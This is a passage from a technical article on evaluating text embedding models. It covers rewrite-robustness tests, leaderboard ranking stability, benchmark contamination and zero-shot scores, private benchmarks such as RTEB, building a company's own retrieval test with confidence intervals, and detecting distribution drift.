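The differences are fairly small, given that the same raters differed from the dataset's official ratings by 0.79 to 0.99 points on the untouched pairs. But a shift of half a point can change the order of two pairs, and Spearman's correlation depends on that order. Even a perfect encoder would therefore score somewhat lower, and Frank and Afli did not measure how much. They didn't run this check on plain expansion, on summaries or on texts translated into different languages. They also found signs that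 some of the paid raters had used AI to do the work.

The choice of rewriting model matters as well. Frank and Afli repeated the English test on three encoders with a different one, Qwen3-8B:

| Rewrite | Change with Gemma 3 | Change with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −4.0 | −2.3 |
| Translate and translate back | −3.0 | −4.4 |
| Change of style | −5.9 | −3.1 |
| Expand | −3.9 | −2.7 |
| Summarize | −6.4 | −1.3 |
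| Expand, then summarize | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| Translate into one language | −11.3 | −12.2 |
| Translate into random languages | −16.5 | −16.8 |
| **Overall** | **−7.9** | **−6.8** |

The overall drops are similar, but the drop from summarizing is nearly five times as large with Gemma as with Qwen3. Gemma's summaries had 37% as many words as the originals, and Qwen3's had 63%. A text cut from 24 words to 9 has probably lost information that no encoder could recover. So the tests give good evidence that rewriting lowers scores, but the size of the loss depends partly on how drastic the rewrites are.

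For practical use, Frank and Afli recommend paraphrasing plus either expanding or summarizing, whichever is closer to the text the system will receive. They would add translation only where users write in several languages.

### Whether rankings survive other datasets and methods

Rankings can also change with how scores are combined, even when all the texts stay the same. Suppose encoder A scores 95, 60 and 60 on three datasets, and encoder B scores 70, 65 and 65. A leaderboard that averages scores would put A first, with 71.7 against 66.7, but one that counts wins would put B first because it scores higher on two of the three datasets.

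Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, studied how often such choices matter. They took scores from the multilingual MTEB leaderboard as of December 2025 and kept only open models with no known training on the relevant datasets. They ranked these models in 15 ways, combining five ranking methods with three ways of weighting the datasets.

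To vary the datasets, the researchers grouped those on which models' scores were closely correlated (above 0.9), then drew one at random from each group. For example, three of the four datasets for French clustering, the task of sorting texts into topics, fall into one group. That group gets three-quarters of the weight in a plain average, but only half when one dataset is drawn from each group.

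They looked closely at English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. This is how the nine tasks came out:

| Task | Did leading positions hold when the datasets changed? | Correlation with the MTEB leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Finding translations | Yes, in all five languages | 0.85–0.98 |
| Search | Yes, in four languages | 0.50–0.92 |
| Classification | Too few datasets in most languages | 0.93–0.97 |
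| Sentence similarity | Too few datasets in most languages | 0.50–0.97 |
| Judging pairs of texts | Too few datasets in most languages | 0.65–0.77 |
| Clustering | Testable only in English and French | 0.45–0.72 (English) |
| Assigning several labels | Too few datasets in most languages | As low as 0.57 |
| Reordering search results | Too few datasets in most languages | – |
| Reordering by instruction | Datasets only in English | – |

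Where a task had too few distinct datasets, the researchers could vary only the ranking method. Models near the top often kept their positions, but this doesn't show whether they would keep them on new data. In English search, only one model, bilingual-embedding-large, held its position under changes to both the datasets and the ranking method.

The dataset test is also mild. It replaces a dataset only with another on which the models already get nearly the same scores, so large changes in rank are unlikely. A company's own documents may not resemble any of the groups of datasets.

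Across all tasks, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues found that only Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B was consistently near the top in all five languages. The same model had the lowest original English score of the eleven encoders in HTEB. The two studies used different datasets and compared the model with different sets of other models. HTEB also used instructions written for the study, and it cites work showing that such encoders can be highly sensitive to how an instruction is worded. Whatever the cause, a rank that holds across 15 ranking methods may not hold when another team tests the model.

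### Word-swap tests in model-validation software

ValidMind, which makes software for testing and documenting models, sells several simpler versions of these tests for embeddings. In *StabilityAnalysisKeyword*, the user supplies a list of words and their replacements, and the software runs the model on the data before and after the swap. *StabilityAnalysisSynonyms* takes replacements from WordNet, a general dictionary of synonyms, and by default swaps each word with a probability of 0.02.

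ValidMind also describes a general stability test that compares each text's embedding with that of its altered version. By default, an encoder passes if the average cosine similarity is above 0.7.

That can be very easy to pass. With a swap probability of 0.02, a text of 20 words stays exactly as it was 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), and an unchanged text has a similarity of 1. If the user applies the 0.7 threshold to such texts, the encoder passes as long as the altered ones have an average similarity of about 0.10:

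0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.70

The same threshold is also stricter for some encoders than for others. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs. People had rated the similarity of 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-MPNet but 84.5% with gte-base. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 in gte-base had an average human rating of only about 0.2. An encoder like gte-base can therefore pass a test at 0.7 even if the altered text has little to do with the original.

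Tacheny proposes fitting a curve for each encoder that converts its cosine similarities to the scale of human ratings without changing their order. Before this correction, 29% to 73% of the pairs accepted at a threshold of 0.8 were truly similar, depending on the encoder. After it, the range across all six encoders was 79% to 86%. But the correction depends on the ratings used to fit it, and the converted scores did not match human ratings on two datasets that people had rated under other instructions.

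An encoder can pass a word-swap test without being able to tell different texts apart, because the test only checks that small changes of wording move its embeddings very little. An encoder that gave every text the same embedding would score a perfect 1. The test would be more informative if it also included pairs that look alike but differ in meaning, such as "the tenant may" and "the tenant shall".

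A good model can also fail a synonym test because the swap changed the meaning. WordNet lists "thoughtfulness" as a synonym of "consideration", but the two words mean different things in a contract. A good legal encoder should give the two versions very different embeddings, which the test would count as a failure. ValidMind warns that synonyms may change a sentence's meaning and that WordNet lacks much specialized jargon, which is often what models handle badly in a new domain.

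The keyword test is more useful here because users can choose the words. A hospital could swap brand names of drugs for generic ones, or a company could swap a product's name for its internal code. If the user then compares search results or classifications instead of cosine similarities, the test measures errors that matter in practice. It can still miss errors if the user doesn't know which words are likely to cause them.

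## Whether public benchmark scores predict results on private data

Developers who release an encoder usually report its score on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which Baidya calls the de facto reference leaderboard for embedding models. MTEB uses public texts, so the score is useful to a company only if the encoder's performance carries over to the company's private contracts, support tickets and manuals.

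### What MTEB measures

MTEB fixes the datasets, tasks and measures so that developers can't pick the tests that suit their own models. The encoders stay frozen, and for classification tasks MTEB's software trains a classifier on their embeddings. The current English version has 41 datasets and seven types of task, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). Enevoldsen and colleagues describe a multilingual expansion with more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.

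*Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark's maintainers check results. The leaderboard used to copy the scores that developers published for their own models. Now anyone who submits a score must also supply code that reproduces it, and other contributors can review the submission. Some published scores were hard to reproduce at first because many encoders expect a prefix such as "query:" before the text. Models in the BGE family scored far below their reported results until MTEB's software supported their prefixes.

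These checks make a score repeatable, but an encoder can earn a repeatable score in ways that don't help with anyone else's documents.

### High scores without generalization

The simplest way to inflate a benchmark score is to train on the test items, which can happen by accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in a dataset used to train the open language model Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the error.

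For MTEB, Chung and colleagues worry more about training splits. Many datasets have a training part and a test part drawn from the same source. Suppose an encoder trains on 10,000 messages to one bank's help desk, and the benchmark tests it on 3,000 other messages to the same help desk. The encoder has already learned the bank's products, its customers' phrasing and its labelers' habits. Little of that helps with messages to an insurer. Rewrite tests such as Frank and Afli's HTEB can't remove this advantage, because a reworded message still comes from the same bank.

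Close imitations of test items are harder to find. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for problems that were worded differently from a test problem but had essentially the same solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming benchmark. Standard filters look mainly for shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the imitations.

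The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on imitations of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the one the model had not trained on. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance there. Training on texts that were merely similar to MuSR's problems barely changed the score. The model had apparently learned how to do MuSR specifically, which a test on unseen MuSR problems would not have revealed.

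These experiments used language models that answer questions, so the gains may not be the same size for encoders. But many encoders, including NV-Embed-v2, start out as language models. They may have been trained on imitations of the test data before their embedding training began, and a list of the datasets used for embedding training would not show this.

A developer can also fit a benchmark without training on anything like it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and would each average 70 over unlimited test data, but their benchmark scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 20 will score about 70.9 on average, but the extra 0.9 points are due to luck and will disappear on new data.

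Given enough chances to check the benchmark score, a program could get a high score without a useful encoder. It could assign a vector to each document in one public dataset, change the vectors slightly, check the score and keep the changes that raise it. The result might beat every encoder on that dataset but have no vector for any document outside it. Such a score reflects how well the search worked and gives no reason to expect good results on another collection.

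*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares public and hidden scores in a competition for AI agents. The organizers took each team's best public submission and ran it on hidden tasks:

| | Planning track | Execution track |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

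In planning, public scores were too high but still partly predicted hidden scores. In execution, the average was nearly the same on both tests, but a team's public score did not predict its hidden score. One public leader fell from 72.7 to 45.5. The individual scores cited in the analysis are all multiples of 1/11, which suggests that the public test had about 11 tasks, each worth about nine points. With so few tasks, luck strongly affects which of a team's attempts scores best. MTEB is far larger, so this effect on its rankings should be smaller.

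### The zero-shot score

MTEB's maintainers can't inspect most developers' training data, so they ask for a list of the datasets used. From this list they calculate a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on / all benchmark datasets)

Chung and colleagues give the example of E5-Mistral-7B, which has a zero-shot score of 95% on the current English benchmark. With 41 datasets, that means it trained on two of them:

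z = 1 − 2/41 = 0.951

The other 39 are new to the model, at least by this count. Chung and colleagues take its strong results across the benchmark as a sign that it generalizes.

They call the measure a coarse estimate. It treats a model that saw a hundred examples from a dataset the same as one that saw them all. It also ignores similar datasets, so an encoder trained on one bank's help-desk messages would still count as zero-shot on another bank's. And a model that scores high on the measure can still have an inflated benchmark average. If training on two of the 41 datasets raised the score on each by 20 points, the overall average would rise by 2 × 20/41, or about one point, while the top three encoders on HTEB's original English texts were only half a point apart.

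The leaderboard's default ranking limits this last problem by using a Borda count, in which a model earns points on each dataset according to how many other models it beats. A large lead on one dataset therefore earns no more than a narrow one.

The highest-ranked models on an older version of the English benchmark had trained on benchmark tasks, and Chung and colleagues warn that lower-ranked models might generalize better. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) says that people often recommend a model with a slightly lower benchmark score and a higher zero-shot score, which is the share of the data that the model did not train on. (A footnote in the post mistakenly gives the reverse definition.) The zero-shot score is a sensible tiebreaker, but a buyer can't use it to calculate how much of a benchmark score came from training on the benchmark, because developers who collect more training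 data may also build better encoders.

The maintainers at first used the score as a filter, so the leaderboard showed only models that scored 100% or whose training data was unknown. This removed the model of a developer who disclosed training on two of 41 datasets, but kept the model of a competitor who had trained on all 41 and disclosed nothing. Users complained that the filter penalized honesty, and the maintainers replaced it with more detailed labels.

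Contributors had anticipated this difficulty in a January discussion on GitHub (2025). One argued for removing models with undisclosed data, because even displaying them "continues to incentivize keeping data hidden." Kenneth Enevoldsen, one of the maintainers, suggested a strict category for models with known data and a looser one that would also include undisclosed models, marked with a warning sign. The looser category would be useful because people use well-known commercial models as a reference point.

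In *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embeddings, seven of 33 models did not list their training datasets in enough detail to show whether they had trained on its tasks. Another 15 had disclosed training on at least one task, and 11 had no overlap. The seven would have received a zero-shot score of 100% by default, but *MVEB* marks them "NA", which at least keeps buyers from mistaking missing information for a lack of overlap. MTEB's rebuilt 2026 leaderboard also lets users see whether a model trained on the benchmark's data, according to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*.

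### RTEB and its private datasets

A test that doesn't depend on disclosure needs data the developer could not have used, such as data that came out after training ended. *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) used SKILLRET, a search benchmark with 4,997 queries, because it came out after the training cutoffs of all the models in the study. This works only until newer models train on the benchmark, and parts of a new dataset may come from old documents.

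Another option is to keep the test data hidden. In October 2025, MTEB's maintainers and others launched a beta of the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB) with 20 open datasets and 13 private ones, in fields such as law, finance, healthcare and programming. The maintainers run the private tests themselves and publish only a description, some statistics and a few examples of each private dataset. According to Hugging Face, a large drop in score from the open to the private datasets suggests that a model has overfitted, and some models already showed a notable drop at launch.

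As with a source drop, some of the loss may only reflect harder data. Take three invented models:

| | Open datasets | Private datasets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 66 | 12 |
| Model B | 74 | 69 | 5 |
| Model C | 70 | 64 | 6 |

Models B and C lose five or six points, which may only reflect the difference in difficulty. Model A loses about twice as much, and the extra loss needs an explanation. Model A leads on the open datasets, but a buyer with private documents has more reason to try model B.

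Overfitting is only one possible explanation. A commenter on the launch post noticed that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets. Seven of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, while only four of the 20 open ones involve a language other than English. An English-only encoder would therefore show a large drop even if it had not overfitted to the open datasets. Comparing scores on the English datasets alone would remove this effect.

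Several of RTEB's private datasets also come from public material. One reuses TAT-QA, a published set of financial questions. Another combines 1,300 pairs written by GPT-3.5 with two public collections, including FiQA, the financial question set that is also part of BEIR. Others contain Japanese laws from a government website and French tax cases from an open repository. A developer may well have trained on these texts without knowing that RTEB used them, so a small drop from public to private scores is weaker evidence of generalization than it looks.

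About half of RTEB's datasets were originally question-answering tests. Hugging Face warns that the questions in such datasets may share many words with the passages that answer them, which favors word matching. In one private German legal dataset, similarity under BM25, a word-matching method, helped decide which documents counted as relevant.

Buyers also have to trust the people who hold the data. The maintainers promise not to publish models trained on the private datasets, and to test on those datasets only through public channels, but outsiders can't check this. Frank Liu, who co-wrote the launch post, belongs to both the RTEB and Voyage AI groups on Hugging Face, according to his profile there. Voyage AI sells embedding models, though his membership isn't evidence that the company saw the private data. Testing a model that runs only on its seller's servers also means sending the test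 texts to those servers.

MTEB's maintainers later removed the column of private results. The notice on the *RTEB Multilingual* page describes the removal as temporary, and the notice was still there on November 30, 2026. The maintainers' code change also took the private datasets out of the ranking, so a model's position now depends only on the open ones. Buyers can no longer use the leaderboard to see the gap between a model's open and private scores.

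### Generated queries and real ones

A company that wants to test search on its own documents, which no benchmark contains, may not have any queries, especially before it launches a search tool. A language model can write some. *Generative Benchmarking* (Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such queries stand in for real ones. Three of the four researchers work at Chroma, which sells a vector database (software that stores and searches embeddings). Chroma has an interest in persuading companies to build their own search tests, though it made none of the encoders compared.

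The researchers first tried public datasets. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a query for a passage from Wikipedia, it sometimes produced the dataset's own query word for word, such as "How does a PWM anemometer measure wind velocity?" They conclude that the model had memorized parts of these datasets. Some of the matches may instead have occurred because a short passage about one thing often suggests one obvious question. Either way, a test built from public documents may include text that the models were trained on.

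The more useful experiment used queries from a support bot at Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers and employs the fourth researcher. The researchers examined 693 of the 2,003 distinct queries from real users by hand. They checked the top ten results from each of four encoders, and searched the documentation themselves if none was relevant. They found a relevant document for 560 queries. The other 133, or 19%, had no answer in the documentation.

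Before generating queries, the researchers used a language model to remove unsuitable documents, such as news about a startup's funding. On a sample of 250 documents, the model's choices agreed with human ones 46% of the time at first and 75% after five rounds of changes to its instructions. The researchers then gave Claude a description of the bot and examples of real queries, and it wrote one query for each of the 8,490 remaining documents.

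Recall@10 here is the share of queries for which the matching document appears in the top ten:

| Encoder | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, generated | nDCG@10, real | nDCG@10, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage 3 Large | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.402 | 0.512 |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| Jina v3 | 0.511 | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| Text Embedding 3 Small | 0.439 | 0.530 | 0.282 | 0.397 |

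The four encoders rank in the same order on real and generated queries by recall, but the last two swap places by nDCG@10. Hong and colleagues conclude that generated queries closely reflect real performance, but the table supports this better for the encoders' order than for their scores. Generated queries raised every encoder's nDCG@10 by between 0.05 and 0.12. The gaps between encoders also changed. Text Embedding 3 Small trailed Jina v3 by 0.07 in recall on real queries, for example, but was practically level with it on generated ones.

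Generated queries are probably easier because the model can see the answer when it writes them. A real user may not know the right term, or may ask about something the documents don't cover. When Claude wrote queries without the description and examples, the encoders ranked in a similar order, but their scores were overstated even more. A company could use generated queries to rule out weak encoders, but it should not expect the same scores on real queries.

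The models also ranked differently than on MTEB. Jina v3 consistently beat Text Embedding 3 Large on MTEB's English tasks but found the right document less often here. The difference is four points of recall on one company's documentation, and the researchers give no confidence interval. They acknowledge that one set of production data is not enough to show how well the method works elsewhere.

### A buyer's own test

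InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* reports that the head of AI at the software company Copyleaks called a private benchmark on one's own task the best predictor of success. Tom Aarsen, who co-authored RTEB, agreed but added that not everyone has the data ready. Such a benchmark requires a modest amount of data, though.

Small tests can reproduce the rankings of large ones. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) cut existing search benchmarks down to small samples, and the resulting model rankings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with those from the full benchmarks. An earlier set of this kind, NanoBEIR, has about 50 queries per dataset. But these rankings average over many datasets and include weak models as well as strong ones, so a company choosing between two good models for one collection needs more than 50 queries.

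Suppose a maker of industrial pumps wants to choose between two encoders for searching its 20,000 pages of manuals. It should test both on all 20,000 pages if it can, because a smaller sample contains fewer wrong pages that could rank above the right one, which raises every encoder's score. If the full collection is too large, the sample should include wrong pages that closely resemble the right ones.

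The company takes its queries from search logs, removes duplicates, and separates rare queries from ordinary ones. A query is rare if it contains a word, such as a part number, that occurs on fewer than ten of the pages. If 20% of the logged queries are rare, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 40 of them, too few to measure the errors that unfamiliar terms cause. So the company draws 100 rare queries and 100 ordinary ones. If users have stopped searching for part numbers, staff who handle such requests can write the missing queries.

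Next, people label which pages are relevant. For each query, they look at the top ten results from encoder A, encoder B and BM25, mixed together so that they can't tell which system found which page. If none of the results is relevant, they search by hand, because leaving such queries out would remove the hardest cases. In the sample from Weights & Biases, 76 of the 560 answerable queries had a matching document that none of the four encoders had placed in its top ten. Queries with no answer anywhere belong in a separate test of whether the system can decline to answer.

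Both encoders then run on the same queries and the same passages, each with the prefix or prompt that its developer recommends. The company counts a query as a success if a relevant page is among the top five results:

| | Ordinary queries | Rare queries |
|---|---|---|
| Both encoders succeed | 80 | 40 |
| Only A succeeds | 6 | 8 |
| Only B succeeds | 8 | 22 |
| Neither succeeds | 6 | 30 |
| **A's success rate** | **86%** | **48%** |
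| **B's success rate** | **88%** | **62%** |

Encoder B leads in both groups, but some of its lead may be luck. If d is the difference between the success rates, s the share of queries on which only one encoder succeeds, and n the number of queries, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

d ± 1.96 × √[(s − d²) / n]

For the rare queries, d is 0.14 and s is 0.30, since the encoders differ on 30 of 100 queries:

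0.14 ± 1.96 × √[(0.30 − 0.0196) / 100] = 0.14 ± 0.10

Encoder B's advantage on rare queries is therefore between about 4 and 24 points. On ordinary queries, the same formula gives it an advantage of 2 points, plus or minus 7, so either encoder could be better.

Using the same queries for both encoders narrows the interval, because a query that is hard for both lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. With a different set of 100 rare queries for each encoder, the margin would have been about 14 points instead of 10.

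To estimate the difference for all users, the company must weight the two groups by how often they occur, 80% and 20%:

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 14 = 4.4 points

The margin combines in a similar way:

√[(0.8 × 7.3)² + (0.2 × 10.4)²] = 6.2 points

The overall difference therefore lies between about −2 and 11 points. If the company had simply pooled its 200 queries, it would have found an 8-point advantage for B, with an interval from 2 to 14, and concluded that B was better overall. That would have been a mistake, because rare queries made up half of the test set but make up only a fifth of real queries.

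If a wrong part number is expensive, the company has good reason to choose B. If it cares only about the average user, 200 queries are too few to decide, and about 400 would be needed to reduce the margin of error to 4.4 points. For a graded measure such as nDCG@10, the company can calculate the difference for each query and use the average difference plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.

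The company can also overfit its own test. If it tries ten encoders, several passage lengths and a dozen prompts on the same 200 queries, the winning combination's score will be partly due to luck, like that of the best of the 20 model versions. It should set aside some labeled queries at the start and use them only once, to compare the finalists.

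## Detecting a shift and adapting to it

A test on a company's own queries describes its text at one point in time. After launch, customers raise new topics and the company releases new products, and usually nobody labels the new messages. Drift detectors therefore compare new text with old text, which requires no labels. The comparison can show that the inputs have changed, but it is much harder to tell from it whether accuracy has fallen.

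### Three detectors

One way to detect a shift is to train a classifier to tell old data from new, the same kind of classifier that estimates the divergence in the Ben-David bound. Suppose a retailer wants to know whether its customers' messages changed between January and June. It takes 1,000 messages from each month, embeds them and labels them "old" or "new". It trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the accuracy should be close to 50%. It would exceed 53% by chance only about 3% of the time, so a result of 60% is clear evidence of a shift. The retailer can then read the messages that the classifier most confidently labeled "new".

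Even a small shift can produce clear evidence, though. With a million test messages, an accuracy of 50.2% would be conclusive.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does not require training a classifier. In its simplest form, which Bao and colleagues used to compare queries with documents, it is the distance between the average embeddings of two sets of text. This form misses any change that leaves the average the same. Suppose one number in an embedding indicates how technical a message is. It is 0 for two messages from January, and −2 and 2 for two from June. Both pairs average 0, though the June messages are quite different from the January ones.

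The full version uses a kernel, a function that gives a similarity for any pair of embeddings. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. If x and x′ are old texts and y and y′ are new ones, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

In the example, with σ at 1, the old messages have an average similarity of 1 to each other. The new ones average 0.50, because each has a similarity of 1 to itself and almost 0 to the other. The average similarity between old and new is 0.135. MMD² is 1 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.135, or 1.23, even though the old and new embeddings have the same average.

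*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes MMD as a way to test whether both samples come from the same distribution. To see how large a value could arise by chance, an operator can mix the old and new messages, split them at random into two groups 1,000 times, and calculate MMD for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value as large as the original value, the operator concludes that the messages have changed.

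Some tests replace the shuffling with a formula for the threshold, which is faster but can be wrong. *ASK-NN* (2026) used a nearest-neighbor test to compare research abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4. With the formula, the false alarm rate could differ from the intended 5%, so the paper also tried a version that shuffles the labels. Even if the rate is exactly 5%, an operator who runs one test a week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

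Another approach is to track how dense regions of the embedding space fill up or empty. Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, has patented a method of this kind. It finds the regions where the old embeddings are concentrated, then follows the share of new texts that fall in each. For the retailer, the result might look like this:

| Region | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 45% | 40% |
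| Refunds | 30% | 25% |
| Accounts | 15% | 30% |
| Product questions | 10% | 5% |

One simple measure of the total shift is half the sum of the absolute changes, which here is 15 points. The table also shows which regions to examine. If the retailer introduced a new login procedure in May, the messages in the "Accounts" region will probably be about that. But the regions come from January's messages, so messages on a new topic are counted in the nearest existing region. A change within one region, such as a new reason for refunds, may not show in the table at all. More regions make the method more sensitive, but in Fiddler AI's tests on three text datasets the gains leveled off at between 6 and 10 regions.

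All three detectors depend on the encoder. Fiddler AI found that word2vec embeddings were generally poor at revealing drift, while several newer encoders did well. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a shift may concern information that the text contains but the model's representation omits. If an encoder loses the name "Quelbrix", and employees start asking about Quelbrix instead of an older product, the embeddings may hardly move. The same loss then causes search errors and hides them from the detector.

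### Drift without errors, and errors without drift

The clearest demonstration that drift need not cause errors comes from medical images. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) examines a model that classifies small images of tissue as tumor or normal by comparing each image's embedding with the embeddings of a description of a tumor and a description of normal tissue. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two others had different scanners.

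To make the drift scores readable, they first drew 20 batches from the reference hospitals and compared each with the whole reference set. The average gave a baseline for ordinary variation. They then divided the scores of the two new hospitals by that baseline:

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, compared with baseline | About 25 times | About 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, compared with baseline | About 130 times | About 270 times |
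| Change in AUROC | About −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

MMD did not indicate which hospital had the problem. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal spread of the data, was twice as large at the hospital where the model did slightly better. There were 20 batches per new hospital, but all the batches from one hospital share a scanner, so this compares only two cases. That is enough to show that a large shift can be harmless, but not how often it is.

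Text can also shift in a way that is easy to detect but doesn't make the task harder. If a retailer's chat software starts adding "Sent from the app" to every message, a classifier can separate old messages from new ones perfectly, but complaints are as easy to recognize as before.

With concept shift, errors can rise without any drift in the inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an artificial example. A classifier is perfect on the source domain. In use, the same inputs arrive with the same frequencies, but each label has a fixed probability of being replaced by a random wrong one. If that probability is 20%, accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. A detector that uses only inputs cannot detect this shift, however much data it has. The lender that tightens its rules would have the same problem.

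Only labels can reveal such a shift, but a modest number may be enough. In the artificial example, every input is equally likely to have a wrong label, so the operator only has to estimate one error rate. If the operator labels 100 randomly chosen cases and the classifier is right on 80, its accuracy is 80%, plus or minus about 8 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 100% to 80%, but detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take several hundred labels. Random choice matters because other sources of labels can be biased. Customers' complaints, for example, reveal only the errors that customers notice.

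### Predicting accuracy without labels

Some methods go further and estimate the new accuracy itself. Importance weighting takes old texts with known answers and gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones. Suppose a complaint classifier is right on 95% of long e-mails and 75% of short ones. If 90% of e-mails are long, its overall accuracy is 93%. In chat, only 20% of messages are long, so the estimate is

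0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%

The estimate relies heavily on a few texts. In a test set of 1,000 e-mails, only 100 are short, and each of those now counts eight times. It also assumes that a short chat message is exactly as hard as a short e-mail. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume no concept shift. Methods that assume this would miss the lender's change of rules.

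In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) tested whether drift measures could predict accuracy for text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on one domain at a time. The tasks were judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews, divided by product category or by year, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Three kinds of drift can be measured for each new text. Vocabulary drift is high if the text's content words, such as nouns and verbs, were rare in the training data. Structural drift is high if its sequences of parts of speech were rare there. Semantic drift is based on comparing each word's embedding in the new text with its embeddings in the training data, which might reveal that "consideration" is being used in its legal sense. An older alternative is the cosine distance between the fine-tuned model's embedding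 of the new text and its embeddings of the training texts.

To predict accuracy from drift, they used labeled source texts to fit a formula that gives the probability that the model will be right, based on the drift scores. They then applied the formula to each target text and averaged the probabilities to get the predicted accuracy.

| | Product categories | Review years | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
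| Average change in accuracy, in points | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Ranking of single texts (AUROC), three drift measures | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Ranking of single texts (AUROC), embedding distance | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Error in predicted accuracy, three drift measures | 52% | 85% | 81% |
| Error in predicted accuracy, embedding distance | 82% | 237% | 142% |

The last two rows give the error as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy won't change, so anything above 100% is worse than no forecast. Embedding distance was much better at picking out the texts that the model would get wrong, but on two of the three datasets it predicted overall accuracy less well than assuming no change.

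These two results are compatible. If the true chances of a right answer for three texts are 95%, 90% and 85%, a forecast of 65%, 60% and 55% ranks them correctly but puts average accuracy 30 points too low. In one case, accuracy fell from 87.9% on telephone conversations to 84.1% on fiction. The forecast from the three drift measures was off by 0.9 points, and the one from embedding distance was off by 7.2. An operator could therefore use embedding distance to choose which messages a person should check, but shouldn't use it to report an accuracy figure.

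The losses in this study were small, and in many cases accuracy rose in the new domain. For product categories, assuming no change in accuracy was typically off by about 1.5 points, and using the three drift measures reduced that error to about 0.8. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same formula would predict a loss as large as the 24 points that Calderon and colleagues found on aspect-based sentiment.

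Newer work combines several measures and learns how they relate to accuracy. *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (2026) does this for models that translate questions into database queries. It generates many artificial datasets with known answers, measures how far each is from the training data in embedding space, and trains a second model to predict accuracy from those distances. The combination was much more strongly related to accuracy than plain Euclidean distance was. This approach learns from actual losses instead of extrapolating from the source domain, but its forecasts are likely to be less accurate if the artificial datasets don't resemble the real one.

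In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) built 192 pairs of training and test data from real requests to OpenAI's chatbots. The test requests came from a later period, a different group of users or a different place than the training requests. For each pair, they trained one model on the original training requests and another on requests like those in the test. GPT-4o judged whose answers were better. The models trained on the original requests lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group changed.

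A model that is slightly worse on nearly every request would lose nearly every comparison, so these figures do not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. Various OpenAI models wrote the training answers, and some groups of users may have received better ones, which may also explain part of the difference.

Seegmiller and Preum measured drift with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is lower when two sets of texts differ more. The score averaged 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between places. Drift and the loss both grew over time, but this is weak support for using drift to forecast the loss, since any two quantities that grow with time will be correlated.

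An operator can also monitor the classifier's output instead of its input. A well-calibrated classifier is right on 90% of the texts to which it assigns a probability of 90%, so its average confidence estimates its accuracy. In Guan and Zhou's experiment, confidence was a better guide to the model's performance than drift. The model's probabilities clustered around 50% at the hospital where it failed but remained well separated at the other.

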